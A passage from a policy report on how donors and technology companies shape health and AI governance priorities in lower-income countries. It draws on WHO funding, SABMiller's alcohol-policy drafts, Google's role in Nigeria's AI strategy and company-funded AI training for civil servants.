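| Polio | $3.2 billion | almost 60% |
| Vaccine projects | $2.9 billion | over half |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

BMJ Group puts the share for noncommunicable diseases at less than 1%. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* lists $51.8 million for work on smoking, which is just under 1%, and $58.5 million for cervical cancer, which would take the total to 2%. Both shares are tiny, and the difference probably depends on whether cervical cancer, which a vaccine against a virus can prevent, counts as an infectious disease.

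These grants matter because many ministries rely on WHO for advice. A researcher in Malawi told Parkhurst and colleagues that the country had no body of its own to compile the data for a change in malaria drugs, so WHO made the final decision. About 90% of WHO's revenue now comes from voluntary contributions, and donors earmark about 90% of those, which leaves roughly a fifth of its revenue free of donors' conditions. In the early 1970s, membership fees alone supplied 75% of its revenue.

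The Queen Mary researchers blame member states more than the foundation, because governments refused for decades to raise their fees in line with WHO's needs. The foundation told CIDRAP that governments should fund and lead WHO, and that it hoped its own share of the funding would shrink. WHO replied that work on one area of health can strengthen others.

### Why a lopsided budget can be right

Dollars per DALY is useful for spotting possible misallocation of funding, but not for confirming it. Its biggest flaw is that it compares spending with the size of a problem, when a donor should care about how much good the next dollar does. Suppose disease A causes the loss of ten million healthy years and disease B one million. If saving a year costs $1,000 for A and $10 for B, a donor with $5 million could save 5,000 years by treating A or 500,000 by treating B, so the donor should start with B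 even though A does ten times the harm.

Polio raises a further difficulty, because success makes the ratio of spending to disease burden look worse. If donors spend $100 million a year on a disease that causes a million DALYs, the ratio is $100 per DALY. If vaccination then cuts the burden to 40,000 DALYs and spending stays the same, the ratio rises to $2,500, even though donors are no more wasteful than before. Ending vaccination then could let the disease return, while eradication would permanently remove the cost of vaccination. If eradication is feasible, it can justify spending far more than the current number of cases would suggest.

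A donor's budget can also be lopsided because other funders cover the rest. The Queen Mary researchers see no problem when others pay for health systems, but they worry about the subjects that no large donor wants, which they call a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget. Stürenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own figures, which leave out government and household spending. They treat matching aid to DALYs as one point of reference among several, and list cost-effectiveness, equity and contagion control as good reasons to depart from it.

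Donor funding is a particularly bad measure of a government's attention to a problem when the remedy is a law. Raising tobacco taxes or limiting salt in food takes political effort and a few good lawyers but little aid, so a government could do a great deal about heart disease while receiving almost no donor money for it. Most AI regulation also needs little money. A ministry might need only two officials and a year to write a decent rule on workplace surveillance, so the amounts funders give to different AI risks are a poor guide to which ones the ministry is working on.

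### Two foundations in India

Foundations can also start from what a government is neglecting. *Does 'giving' influence governance?* (Nambiar, Saligram and Sheikh, 2012) compared two foundations that have worked for decades in India, a lower-middle-income state.

The Sir Ratan Tata Trust, an Indian family trust, funded work on subjects that national health policy had long given low priority, including rural and tribal health, mental health and disability. It supported established people and organisations active in making health policy, but did not work directly with the public health system. The US-based Rockefeller Foundation acted more directly, funding a campaign against hookworm that put a little-known disease on India's health agenda. The foundation also introduced the approach of tackling one disease at a time through a technical programme, which set a precedent for its later role in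 health planning. More recently, it has supported work on the health system as a whole.

The study is a short conference abstract based on published literature and public records, and it does not estimate what India would have done without either foundation. It still undercuts any simple rule that foreign money distorts and local money helps, because both foundations influenced policy and they differed in how they chose their subjects. Even the Tata trust had to decide which gaps deserved filling.

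In AI governance, a funder filling gaps would ask a ministry which risks it had no staff for and pay for work on them. A funder following the Rockefeller model would arrive with one risk already chosen, a method for dealing with it and the money to start. The Rockefeller model is likely to be more common because it is easier to manage and to report on to a board.

### What AI grants pay for

Dedicated funding for AI in development is still small next to health aid. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, estimate it at $350 million to $600 million a year, while development aid for health came to about $41 billion in 2019. They also report that the AI money is concentrated in roughly a dozen institutions, so Shiffman's worry about donors copying one another is relevant. If the three or four largest choose the same problem, a ministry that wants funding for a different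 one has few other donors to ask.

The table sorts some of the main commitments by purpose. *Adoption* means getting people or governments to use AI, and *oversight* means checking what AI systems do or enforcing rules on them.

| Funding | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million in grants, model credits and technical support | Adoption, in health, education and economic mobility |
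| Horizon 1000 (OpenAI and the Gates Foundation) | AI tools for 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and three other countries | Adoption, in health |
| Google.org in Kenya | Training for 3,000 young people | Skills |
| Current AI | $400 million at its launch in 2025, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years | Mainly research and advocacy so far |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | $500 million pledged over five years | Mainly research and advocacy so far |
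| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $73.5 million to 144 organisations | Mainly research and advocacy so far |

The sums are not strictly comparable. The $200 million includes credits for using Anthropic's models, and a credit's stated value depends on the price the company charges, which may be well above the cost of providing the service. Current AI, Humanity AI and the McGovern Foundation also give outside lower-income states, so only part of their totals will reach those states.

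Still, it is fairly clear that AI companies' grants go to adoption and skills. Current AI, Humanity AI and the McGovern Foundation say they want to steer AI towards the public interest. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that these funders' grants have so far gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, public education and community work. Some of that work supports oversight indirectly, since a journalist can expose a harmful system, but none of the money pays for inspectors at a data protection authority.

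A company that funds AI adoption may be giving ministers what they already wanted, so this is not necessarily capture. Governments also put most of their own AI money into building and using the technology, as the budgets of Ethiopia and Kenya showed. Brazil, an upper-middle-income state, plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI by 2028, with less than half of 1% for oversight and governance.

Unlike a grant for polio, the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes tie the problem to the donor's own product. A vaccine programme can usually switch suppliers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that the Anthropic partnership will lead many health, education and farming projects to build on one commercial model, which will then be evaluated on Anthropic's own benchmarks. But they credit the partnership with paying for real services and public datasets.

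### Do funders require anyone to check?

In *Open Veins*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that funders of AI in poorer countries ask applicants to show awareness of responsible AI but do not require independent evaluation of what they build. To their knowledge, none of the dozen or so main institutions makes such an evaluation a binding condition of its funding. They counted fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments of AI systems published over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa, they found no fully published independent audit of a system in use.

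Their own work shows why checking matters. In 2019 and 2020 their organisation, Eticas, audited a system that scored 3.9 million children for risk in a country in South America's Southern Cone, where no state counts as lower-income. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect. But at the cut-off that triggered alerts, the system missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The developers also chose to predict entry into a separation programme because it was the easiest outcome to predict, although many children suffer serious harm without entering one. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it.

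Google.org's support for an alliance that funds impact evaluations shows that at least one corporate funder will pay to find out whether AI programmes work. This only partly answers the charge, because the evaluations are offered rather than required, and project teams that expect bad results can decline to take part. An impact evaluation is also narrower than an audit. It compares people who used a tool with similar people who did not, so it might show that an AI tutor raised test scores without revealing that the company kept the pupils' data or that the tutor failed in one local language. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the two kinds of evaluation belong together, and a funder could easily pay for both.

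The alliance therefore does not refute their claim about binding conditions, but their own work contradicts their broader statement that nobody receives funding to hold deployed systems to account. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published their audit of Robot Laura, software that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. Germany's GIZ worked with them on thirteen lighter assessments of AI projects in Africa and Asia, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool in Uganda that estimates coffee yields from photographs. For the Ugandan tool, the advice included balancing men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any records. Developers cooperated willingly, but those who fixed the problems received no certificate and had no better chance of funding.

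The remaining claim calls for caution, partly because grant agreements are often private and the authors could have missed a condition. They also have a stake in the answer, since Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, whose members would get more work if funders made evaluation compulsory. A funder could easily settle the matter by publishing a grant agreement that requires evaluation.

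If the claim is right, AI grants are likely to repeat what happened with HIV data in Kenya. An adoption programme has to report to its funder, so it will count the clinics it reached and the people it trained. Without a requirement to evaluate, nobody has to count the patients the software misjudged. An official who later ranks problems for the next national plan will have good figures on how far AI has spread but almost none on the harm it did.

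## Company help in drafting national policy

Outsiders can also help write the national plan. A small ministry has good reason to accept, because drafting ties up its few skilled people and correcting someone else's text is quicker than starting from nothing. The danger is that officials then debate what is in the draft and never consider what its author left out.

### Four alcohol policies from one source

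In the 2000s the brewer SABMiller helped several African governments draft national alcohol policies. In *Alcohol policies out of context*, Bakke and Endal (2010) compared the drafts from Lesotho, Malawi, Uganda and upper-middle-income Botswana. Both work for FORUT, a Norwegian development organisation, and got the drafts from charities that had taken part in the consultations.

SABMiller worked with the International Center for Alcohol Policies (ICAP), a Washington body funded by the largest drinks companies. The drafts came out of workshops for officials, companies and charities. Mitch Ramsay, SABMiller's policy manager for Africa, and Keith Evans, a South Australian health official who was also a consultant to ICAP, reportedly ran the workshops.

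Evans told Bakke and Endal that he began each workshop by saying he represented neither the Australian authorities nor the industry. But Ramsay told them that SABMiller had enabled Evans to take part, and the acknowledgements in two drafts describe him only as a consultant from the government of South Australia. A minister reading those acknowledgements would have assumed that a friendly government had sent an expert. In the two drafts that list participants, about 40% of those listed came from the industry and fewer than 20% from charities and civil society.

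The Lesotho and Malawi drafts were Word files, and their properties gave the author as "mramsay" and the company as SABMiller Africa Asia. Ramsay explained that the participants had invited him to write up their proposals. That could account for his name, but it doesn't explain why people in two countries would have proposed the same things in the same words. The two documents were 35 and 38 pages long, and an electronic comparison turned up only 108 differences:

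- 47 were country names or local facts.
- 23 were small changes of wording.
- 12 were passages that someone had moved.
- 26 changed the meaning, though sometimes only slightly.

Bakke and Endal saw no sign of adaptation to local conditions even in the last group. One aim in Malawi's draft was to "move all Malawians to safer drinking patterns", although a WHO survey had found that 77% of Malawians did not drink. Botswana's draft was also very similar. Uganda's had a different structure, but many of its paragraphs matched.

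The omissions are easier to judge than in most fields because independent researchers working with WHO had already published a list of measures that reduce harm from alcohol, including taxes, limits on opening hours and the number of outlets, a minimum purchase age and roadside breath tests. The drafts included only a few measures from the list, such as a review of blood alcohol limits for drivers. They emphasized public education, personal responsibility and letting the industry regulate its own marketing. The drafts also gave the industry seats on a national alcohol council, which would oversee the policy and review it every four or five years. Companies that had donated drafting help once would therefore have gained a permanent say in alcohol policy.

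Company involvement did not always produce this result. Kenya's government wrote an alcohol policy with some industry involvement, and Bakke and Endal found that it reflected the independent evidence much better. In Uganda, whose draft differed most from the other three, parliament had started the work and given it to the health ministry before the industry joined. In the other three countries, companies seem to have started the work. Who starts the drafting may therefore matter more than whether companies take part, though a handful of countries is too few to establish that.

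In its 2008 annual report, SABMiller listed Lesotho's adoption of a national policy in October 2007 as a result of its efforts, and named five more countries where policies were nearly complete. Botswana's draft had sat unused for almost two years when it resurfaced in mid-2008, just as the new president, Ian Khama, suggested raising alcohol taxes. Even an unadopted draft can be useful to a company if it is ready when a tax looks likely.

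The effect of exposing this is much less clear. Bakke and Endal hoped that governments would set aside the drafts and wait for the global strategy on alcohol that WHO's member states had called for in 2008. Their article came out too early to show whether any did.

### A liquor bill that never reached parliament

In South Africa, an upper-middle-income state, the government wrote its own liquor bill, and the industry tried to influence how others assessed it. The 2016 bill would have raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, restricted advertising, kept new outlets at least 500 metres from schools and made producers and retailers liable for harm if they broke the rules.

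South African bills like the draft Liquor Amendment Bill go first to the National Economic Development and Labour Council (NEDLAC), where government, business, unions and community groups negotiate before parliament sees the text. For *Alcohol industry involvement in the delayed South Africa Draft Liquor Amendment Bill*, Mitchell, Siwela and colleagues (2025) used the country's access-to-information law to obtain 573 pages of the council's records. They identified 14 industry organisations that had worked on the bill. The task team that reviewed it in 2017 had seven members from industry, five from labour, three from government and apparently none from community groups.

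An independent assessment of the bill's social and economic effects already existed when NEDLAC commissioned another in 2017. An association of liquor brand owners paid for the new assessment, and Mitchell and colleagues conclude that it delayed the bill. Industry groups funded a further assessment in 2022, which was more critical of the proposed measures. Even a free study adds work for an overworked council, because someone has to read it, respond to it and explain why it disagrees with the last one.

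When the government temporarily banned alcohol sales during the pandemic, the industry used donations and legal threats to push for an agreement based on self-regulation. South African Breweries also threatened to withdraw a planned investment because it could not trade. The proposed agreement had failed by 2023, but the bill had still not moved when the study was published.

NEDLAC supplied only five documents for 2017 and none for 2018, 2019 or the first half of 2020, when the bill stalled. Mitchell and colleagues did not study what happened outside the council, so they can't say how much of the delay came from the industry and how much from the government's own doubts. Some of them belong to an alliance that campaigns for stricter alcohol policy.

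### How Nigeria wrote its AI strategy

Nigeria, a lower-middle-income state, drew up its AI strategy with help from several of the companies that an AI law would regulate. The government initiated the effort in 2023, when the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy announced that it would invite leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent around the world to help write a strategy.

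The main drafting event was a workshop in Abuja from 15 to 18 April 2024, with more than 120 participants. FMCIDE's *Dr. Tijani Wraps Up Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop* (2024) names eleven supporters: three companies (Google, Meta and Microsoft), one private foundation (Luminate), two UN agencies (UNESCO and UNDP) and five Nigerian public bodies.

In the week of the workshop, companies were offering the ministry advice on the rules while also discussing projects with it. At the closing dinner the minister, Bosun Tijani, announced that Cisco would help to train staff at the national AI centre and that Awarri, a Lagos start-up, would work with a government agency to build a language model for Nigerian languages. 21st Century Technologies, a Nigerian company, would put more than $2 million into processors for a national computing project.

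News reports described a $3.5 million seed fund for Nigeria's AI strategy and listed Google among its backers. According to Inside Business' *Nigeria's AI Strategy Receives $3.5m Seed Funding*, $2 million of this was an investment by 21st Century Technologies and $1.5 million was direct funding for the AI Collective, a network of Nigerian organisations. Nairametrics' *Nigeria set to launch another $1.5 million AI support fund* (2024) attributes $1.5 million for the same network over the same three years to Luminate. If both reports describe the same money, Google contributed nothing to the seed fund. Google's funding came later and mostly went elsewhere (see the table of main sums).

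| When | Funder and amount | Recipient and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 21st Century Technologies, about $2 million | Processors for the national computing project |
| From 2024 | Luminate, $1.5 million over three years | Data Science Nigeria, Lagos Business School and a journalism centre, to run the AI Collective |
| September 2024 | Google-backed fund, 100 million naira (about $60,000) | Ten start-ups |
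| November 2024 | Gates Foundation, $99,820 | Data Science Nigeria, for an AI governance framework |
| By July 2025 | Google.org, 2.8 billion naira (a little under $2 million) | Data Science Nigeria, for AI skills |
| November 2025 | Google.org, $2.1 million | Five organisations, for AI skills and online safety |

The figures for the start-up fund come from Semafor's *Nigeria begins AI push with Google-backed fund*. The two grants to Data Science Nigeria, a non-profit, appear in the Gates Foundation's *Data Science Nigeria* (2024) and the OECD's *AI Talent Development* (2025). Balogun, Google's director for West Africa, announced the last grant in *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*.

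The ministry published a draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (FMCIDE, 2024) in August 2024 and in it particularly thanked Lagos Business School and Data Science Nigeria. Tijani launched the strategy in Lagos in April 2025 (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*), and the ministry published the final text that September.

### Google's four recommendations

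In April 2024, the month of the workshop, Google published *AI Sprinters*, which advises emerging economies on how to benefit from AI. The ministry summarised this advice in the draft's introduction. The table shows Google's recommendations beside the ministry's summary.

| Heading | What Google asks of governments | Wording in Nigeria's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Put cloud services ahead of traditional IT systems | "100% adoption of cloud-first policies" |
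| People | Pay for AI training at three levels, from basic literacy to deep technical skill | "national AI skill initiatives" |
| Technological innovation | Share data between agencies, open up public data and let data cross borders | "modernise national data systems" |
| Enabling policies | Regulate in proportion to risk, keep privacy and copyright rules that allow the use of publicly available information, support international standards and adopt a national AI strategy | "support AI-enabling regulation" |

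The ministry wrote that these four considerations would help every nation to set its priorities and "thus guide the Nigerian AI strategy". The ministry seems to have been adopting the four points for itself, since Google's advice was for emerging economies in general, though the sentence could also be read as a report of Google's opinion.

Google has a commercial interest in at least three of them. A cloud-first policy requires public bodies to consider renting cloud computing, which Google sells, before buying or running their own systems. Free movement of data across borders lets Google serve Nigeria from data centres abroad. The point about copyright matters to any company that trains models on text from the internet, but an official who read only the ministry's draft would not know that "AI-enabling regulation" included a position on it.

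The Nigerian technology site IT Pulse dates the country's Cloud First Policy to 2019, five years before Google's report, so Google did not necessarily give Nigeria the idea. A new policy replaced it in August 2026. According to the law firm Templars, the new policy makes cloud-first adoption mandatory for federal bodies and requires only certain categories of sensitive data to stay in the country. That is close to what Google recommended. But federal bodies must buy through Galaxy Backbone, a state-owned company, which should give the government more bargaining power than if each ministry signed its own contract.

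Nigeria's government also has its own reasons for wanting this. The *National Cloud Investment Strategy* (2026), from the national IT agency, NITDA, presents Nigeria as the best place in West Africa to build data centres and promises to add to demand through cloud-first rules. It cites a forecast that the Nigerian market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to $3.3 billion in 2030. Google Cloud has pledged to work with local data centres, which makes the company a possible investor as well as an adviser and a supplier.

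The passage about Google probably survives in the final strategy. In the version of the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on the website of the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, references 30 to 72 have the same numbers as in the draft. If the ministry had deleted reference 14, "AI Sprinters", without replacing it, the later references would have moved up by one. *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, a 2026 essay in the American law and policy journal Just Security, also quotes the words "consistent with" from this passage as part of the launched strategy. This is good evidence that the citation survived, but weaker evidence that nobody edited the sentence about guiding the strategy.

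The ministry drew on several models besides Google's. In the draft, it called the Boston Consulting Group's blueprint for national AI strategies "an exceptional starting point" when combined with the World Economic Forum's guidelines. It also used UNESCO's method for assessing whether a country is ready for AI. Only two of the draft's 72 references seem to be to Google's own work, and one of those is a paper by its staff on AI and the UN's development goals. Counting references is a crude measure of influence, though, since a single source can shape a whole document.

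### The 151 contributors

The final strategy ends with a numbered list of 151 contributors and their employers. Sorting the entries by type of employer gives this breakdown:

| Employer | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 51 | 34% |
| Large foreign technology companies | 23 | 15% |
| Other companies | 32 | 21% |
| Nigerian government bodies | 13 | 9% |
| Non-profits, foundations and innovation hubs | 11 | 7% |
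| Data Science Nigeria | 9 | 6% |
| UN agencies | 6 | 4% |
| Media | 4 | 3% |
| A school, and one entry with no employer | 2 | 1% |

The list includes 150 different people, one of whom, from Data Science Nigeria, appears twice. Some employers could fit under another heading, but moving a few entries would not change the overall pattern.

Huawei had seven contributors, more than any other large technology company, although the ministry did not name it as a supporter of the workshop. Meta and Microsoft each had five, Amazon had three, Google had two, and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had one. Google's written report probably helped the company more than its two employees could.

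Companies of all kinds account for 55 entries on the Nigerian list, or 36%. The industry's share in the alcohol workshops was slightly higher, at 40%, but those participants shared an interest in weak limits on drinking. The Nigerian list includes banks and payment firms, which will mostly buy AI and might want protection from its suppliers, so comparing the two shares is unfair to Nigeria.

Some of the local companies had a more direct interest than the foreign ones. Awarri, which was building the government-backed language model, has four entries, twice as many as Google, and 21st Century Technologies has one. A company with a ministry-supported project has good reason to want a strategy that funds more such projects, though critics of foreign influence tend to overlook these firms.

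Only one entry on the list is for the data protection authority, which would have to enforce much of any resulting policy. The list doesn't show who wrote which passage or whose comments the ministry ignored, so a professor who attended one session is listed the same way as someone who drafted a chapter.

### Did the companies capture the strategy?

An essay in Just Security argues that companies that Nigerian law should govern helped write the framework for governing them, and that the language of development made this look like generosity. Google's report favours its own cloud business, and Google then gave $2.1 million to help carry out Nigeria's AI strategy. The essay also objects to the strategy's map of the AI sector, which lists foreign technology companies as enablers and supporters without noting that they are also subject to Nigerian data protection law.

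Some of the details are weaker evidence of company influence than they seem. Just Security describes the workshop as "co-created" with Meta, Microsoft and Google, but the ministry wrote that the three companies and eight other organisations "supported" it, and used "co-create" for the work of all 120 participants. The $2.1 million came after the final text and goes to five outside organisations, not the ministry.

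A large grant from Google.org, Google's charity, to Data Science Nigeria is better evidence for the essay's case, though the essay doesn't discuss it. Data Science Nigeria helped with the draft strategy, has nine entries in the list of contributors and had received the grant before the final text came out. This resembles American cases in which companies' grantees commented on the same rules as their donors. But the grant is for skills training, and Data Science Nigeria also took money from Luminate and the Gates Foundation, whose interests differ from Google's. Nobody has shown that any of these grants changed the text of the strategy.

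The government replies that the process was open. According to National Economy, Tijani described it at the launch as a collaboration between government, universities and the private sector. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry that Nigeria's own contact point submitted, records public feedback, expert reviews and online sessions after the workshop, continuing until January 2025. This differs from the alcohol workshops, where charities had little influence on the drafting. But an open consultation shows only that people could object. The ministry had already settled the structure by then, and commenters usually respond to what they are shown.

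Defenders can also point to the shortage of expertise. The draft cites an estimate by the president of the Nigeria Computer Society that only 3% of the country's IT professionals focus on AI and robotics. A ministry with so few specialists to draw on needs outside help, and companies know things about computing costs and planned products that nobody else does. But the 51 academics, some of them from Stanford, Oxford and University College London, weaken the argument that the help had to come from companies. Nigeria could have asked the companies for facts and left the recommendations to people with less commercial interest in the policy.

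The contents of Nigeria's final strategy are evidence against wholesale capture. The strategy plans an independent AI regulator, an expert group on ethics and a national framework for managing AI risks, whereas SABMiller's drafts put the industry on the body that would oversee it. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) reports that the ministry also drew on UNESCO's ethics recommendation and the American government's risk management framework. It adds that the strategy is not binding and that Nigeria still has no AI law. The planned regulator will not impose any costs on companies until it is created.

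Nigerian politicians are still willing to propose rules that big technology companies would dislike. Buza and Taha describe a Senate bill from February 2025 that would require companies to store Nigerian users' data in the country and open a local office. Foreign companies that earn more than 10 billion naira in Nigeria would also pay a levy. Other bills would create an AI commission and a general law on AI. These proposals come from parliament, but the executive took the opposite position on data in its 2026 cloud policy, so the companies may have had more success with the branch of government they helped.

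It is hard to tell what the ministry would have chosen without the companies. Tijani made his name building up Nigeria's technology industry, and founded CcHUB, one of its main innovation hubs, with outside funding in 2010. He didn't need Google to convince him that Nigeria should adopt AI quickly. On Hall and Deardorff's theory, the companies' help most likely let him do more of what he already favoured, and do it sooner. Chinasa Okolo, a researcher who worked on the strategy, told Semafor that interest from outside funders was one reason more African governments were starting to write AI strategies at all.

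The companies may have had more influence over how officials think about regulation. Google's report presents enabling AI as the purpose of regulation, and the ministry repeated this without comment in its introduction. That could have affected how officials rank the risks named in the strategy, from bias to job losses, but the drafting history alone can't establish that it did.

### Strategies written with other help

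Rwanda and Zimbabwe offer a rough comparison because their main helpers were not AI companies. Just Security reports that Rwanda, a low-income state, developed its AI policy with Germany's GIZ and the World Economic Forum, whose members are mostly large companies. UNESCO gave technical help with the strategy that Zimbabwe, a lower-middle-income state, launched in March 2026, and an American foundation paid for it.

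Rwanda's and Zimbabwe's AI policies look a lot like Nigeria's. Rwanda's describes a $589 million AI sector and calls for "partnering with global players while also building local skills". Zimbabwe's combines "computational sovereignty" with "strategic technology alliances" with foreign partners, and has no detailed budget. If governments use this language with no AI company among the main drafters, its presence in Nigeria's strategy is poor evidence that Google or Microsoft put it there.

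One explanation is that governments everywhere want AI to bring growth without dependence on foreigners, and have no good way to reconcile the two aims. Another is that a small set of advisers carries the same ideas from country to country. The World Economic Forum helped Rwanda directly and supplied one of Nigeria's templates, and Nigeria's list of contributors includes an employee of the Forum's affiliated centre in Rwanda. UNESCO worked on Zimbabwe's strategy, supported Nigeria's workshop and provided an assessment method. Replacing a company with a public agency would remove the sales motive, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a strategy that began with local problems.

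The comparison is weak because it relies on a few sentences in an essay arguing against the language of development in general, and an author looking for a common vocabulary will tend to find it. A proper test would check whether specific commitments, such as cloud-first purchasing or limits on facial recognition, varied with who had helped draft each government's policy.

### What the alcohol case has and the AI case lacks

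The strongest evidence against SABMiller was that drafts for different countries were nearly identical. Lesotho's and Malawi's were so alike that they could hardly have come from separate national discussions. Without that comparison, each government could have said that its policy reflected what its own people wanted, and its draft might have been convincing. There is no comparable finding for AI. Nigeria's draft contains an acknowledged summary of a company's published advice, which is much more ordinary than a government presenting a company's text as its own.

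The alcohol researchers had two further pieces of evidence. The file properties contained a company employee's user name, and the company had helped to bring in a facilitator whom the drafts presented as a foreign official. Google's involvement in Nigeria, by contrast, was public from the start. Outsiders know about it because the ministry named the company in a press release and cited its report by title.

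An agreed list of effective measures made it possible to identify what SABMiller's drafts left out. If an alcohol strategy doesn't mention taxes, a health researcher can point to decades of evidence that they work. AI policy has no such list. A critic could call the absence of independent audits from an AI strategy a serious gap, and a company could reply that audits are unproven, but neither could currently settle the argument with data.

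Bakke and Endal's method would be easy to apply to AI. Most national strategies are public, and software can compare dozens of them with each other and with the World Economic Forum's template, the Boston Consulting Group's blueprint and "AI Sprinters". Shared passages would need careful reading, because governments also copy from one another and from UN documents for innocent reasons. An unacknowledged passage would be stronger evidence of company influence if it appeared in several countries' strategies and in a company's material but in no public template. Early drafts would be more useful than final texts, since officials tend to reword borrowed passages as they revise. Bakke and Endal had early drafts of the alcohol policies only because charities that had attended the meetings passed them on.

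## Company-funded training for officials and regulators

Hundreds of thousands of officials have taken a course on AI, while few help draft a national AI strategy. Technology companies pay for some of the largest courses. Training can also outlast a strategy, because officials take what they learned to their next jobs.

### How the African Development Bank's scheme works

The African Development Bank launched its free training in New York in September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Google and Apolitical supply the platform and content, and the Bank offers the courses to its African member countries. The other partner is the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, led by UNDP and Italy's industry ministry.

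Officials apply online and study at their own pace. According to the Bank's statement on allAfrica, the scheme is for those working on AI in public services, digital infrastructure, public-private partnerships or innovation. An official who enforces data protection law or drafts an AI bill might qualify under one of those categories, but none of them describes that work. The Bank presents the training as a step towards economic growth. A report it published earlier projected that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035, and named skills and trusted governance among five conditions for achieving that gain.

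Google's charity, Google.org, was paying for Apolitical's courses well before the Bank became involved. Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation funded a pilot of Apolitical's training programme, the Government AI Campus. The pilot reached 13,000 public servants. In June 2024 Google.org gave a further $5 million, according to Tech.eu's *Apolitical granted $5M from Google.org for government AI training* (2024). Apolitical planned to use it for five new courses, translation into ten languages, country-specific case studies, and briefings for senior decision-makers. By May 2026 Apolitical counted 500,000 trained officials, so the grant works out at about $10 per official.

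The Bank credits the courses to Stanford University Online and SDA Bocconi, an Italian business school. According to Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025), Stanford's lectures are the basis of one of the three courses the Bank names, *AI Fundamentals for Public Servants*. Apolitical designed another, on leadership, with T. Alexander Puutio, who writes about AI and management. Bocconi helped with a healthcare course that the Bank does not name. An official who reads only the Bank's announcement could easily think that universities wrote all the courses.

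Apolitical states on its introductory course page that it researches and designs all its course content independently, and there is no evidence that Google edits the lessons. A funder can still influence training by choosing to pay for courses on using AI but not for courses on inspecting it.

### Which risks the courses cover

The table compares the three courses that the Bank names with Apolitical's introductory course, which has the most learners.

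| Course | Main subject | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fundamentals for Public Servants | How AI works, current regulation, examples of use | Trust, fairness, privacy and ethics |
| AI Leadership in Government | Preparing staff and office culture to adopt AI | None by name |
| Smarter Procurement with AI | Using AI to improve public purchasing | Ethical and legal risks |
| Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government | First introduction, with practice on AI tools | Wrong or biased predictions about people by public bodies |

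*AI Fundamentals* is the most useful of these to someone writing regulations, because Apolitical promises that learners will review current AI rules and consider how those rules might change.

According to Apolitical, the procurement course teaches officials to use AI when buying things, which is a different skill from buying AI, though the title is easy to misread. A ministry about to sign a contract for an AI system needs to know how to secure the right to audit it, who keeps the data and what it would cost to change supplier. The course's stated aims don't include these topics, and teaching them could cost a company like Google money.

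The introductory course takes about four hours. Rwanda has made it compulsory for all its public servants, and nearly 200,000 people there have completed it, according to Apolitical (2026). Another 100,000 have taken it through India's training platform for civil servants. These two lower-income states therefore account for about three-fifths of the 500,000 officials Apolitical counts worldwide.

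Although the course is company-funded, it is frank about the harm AI can do. The main example in Apolitical's lesson on risk is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly labelled more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters and the government eventually fell. Learners also read about an English trial of software meant to predict which children were in danger. The software missed four out of five of those at risk. In the next lesson, Apolitical promises to "restore AI's reputation" with successful examples, such as Canadian software that checks air cargo records for threats, but it also reminds learners that the Dutch government took 16 years to start putting things right.

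In all these examples of harm, a public body misuses AI or might do so. The lessons on risk do not cover harm from companies' own products, such as deepfakes, software that monitors workers or the algorithms that recommend videos. Apolitical discusses regulating companies later, when it explains that a government is both a regulator and a consumer of AI and asks what could get in the way of regulating the private sector. It then offers to take "the weight of regulating and policymaking off your shoulders" and suggests practising with a tool such as ChatGPT or Google Bard, with exercises that include planning a holiday and asking for a poem about being a public servant.

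This is sensible for a nurse or a clerk, and at least 76% of the Rwandans who completed the course were frontline workers. It is less suitable for the few people who will write Rwanda's AI rules. The public version of the course is also out of date. It still uses the name Bard, which Google dropped in 2024, and its lesson on risk treats the EU's AI Act as a proposal.

Google's money is only one possible reason for the gaps. The lesson suggests ChatGPT, a competitor's product, before Google's own, which would be odd if it were meant to sell Google's products. Apolitical can also point to demand. For its online events in 2024 and 2025, 2,757 people registered to learn how to use AI tools at work, and 845 registered for lessons from around the world on regulating AI. However, the registrants had already joined a platform about using AI in government, and few civil servants anywhere work in regulation.

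By comparison, UNDP's *AI for Government* syllabus has separate parts for government as regulator, user and enabler, so learners spend time on rulemaking. It lists bias, transparency and accountability as problems for regulators, much as Apolitical's material does. It also lists the "ethical, social, and legal implications of AI", a phrase too broad to show which other problems are taught. Company money may therefore help to explain why regulation gets so little time in the courses it funds, but the short list of familiar risks seems to be common to AI training for governments in general.

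### Microsoft's training in Nigeria and Kenya

In Nigeria, Microsoft funds training for learners who include staff of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), which enforces the Data Protection Act of 2023. Microsoft falls under the commission's rules because its cloud services hold personal data. The company has tracked Nigerian data protection law for years, and it drew up a checklist of its cloud customers' obligations under a 2015 bill, including a limit on sending personal data abroad. The commission may also gain a role in checking AI systems under a proposed AI law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

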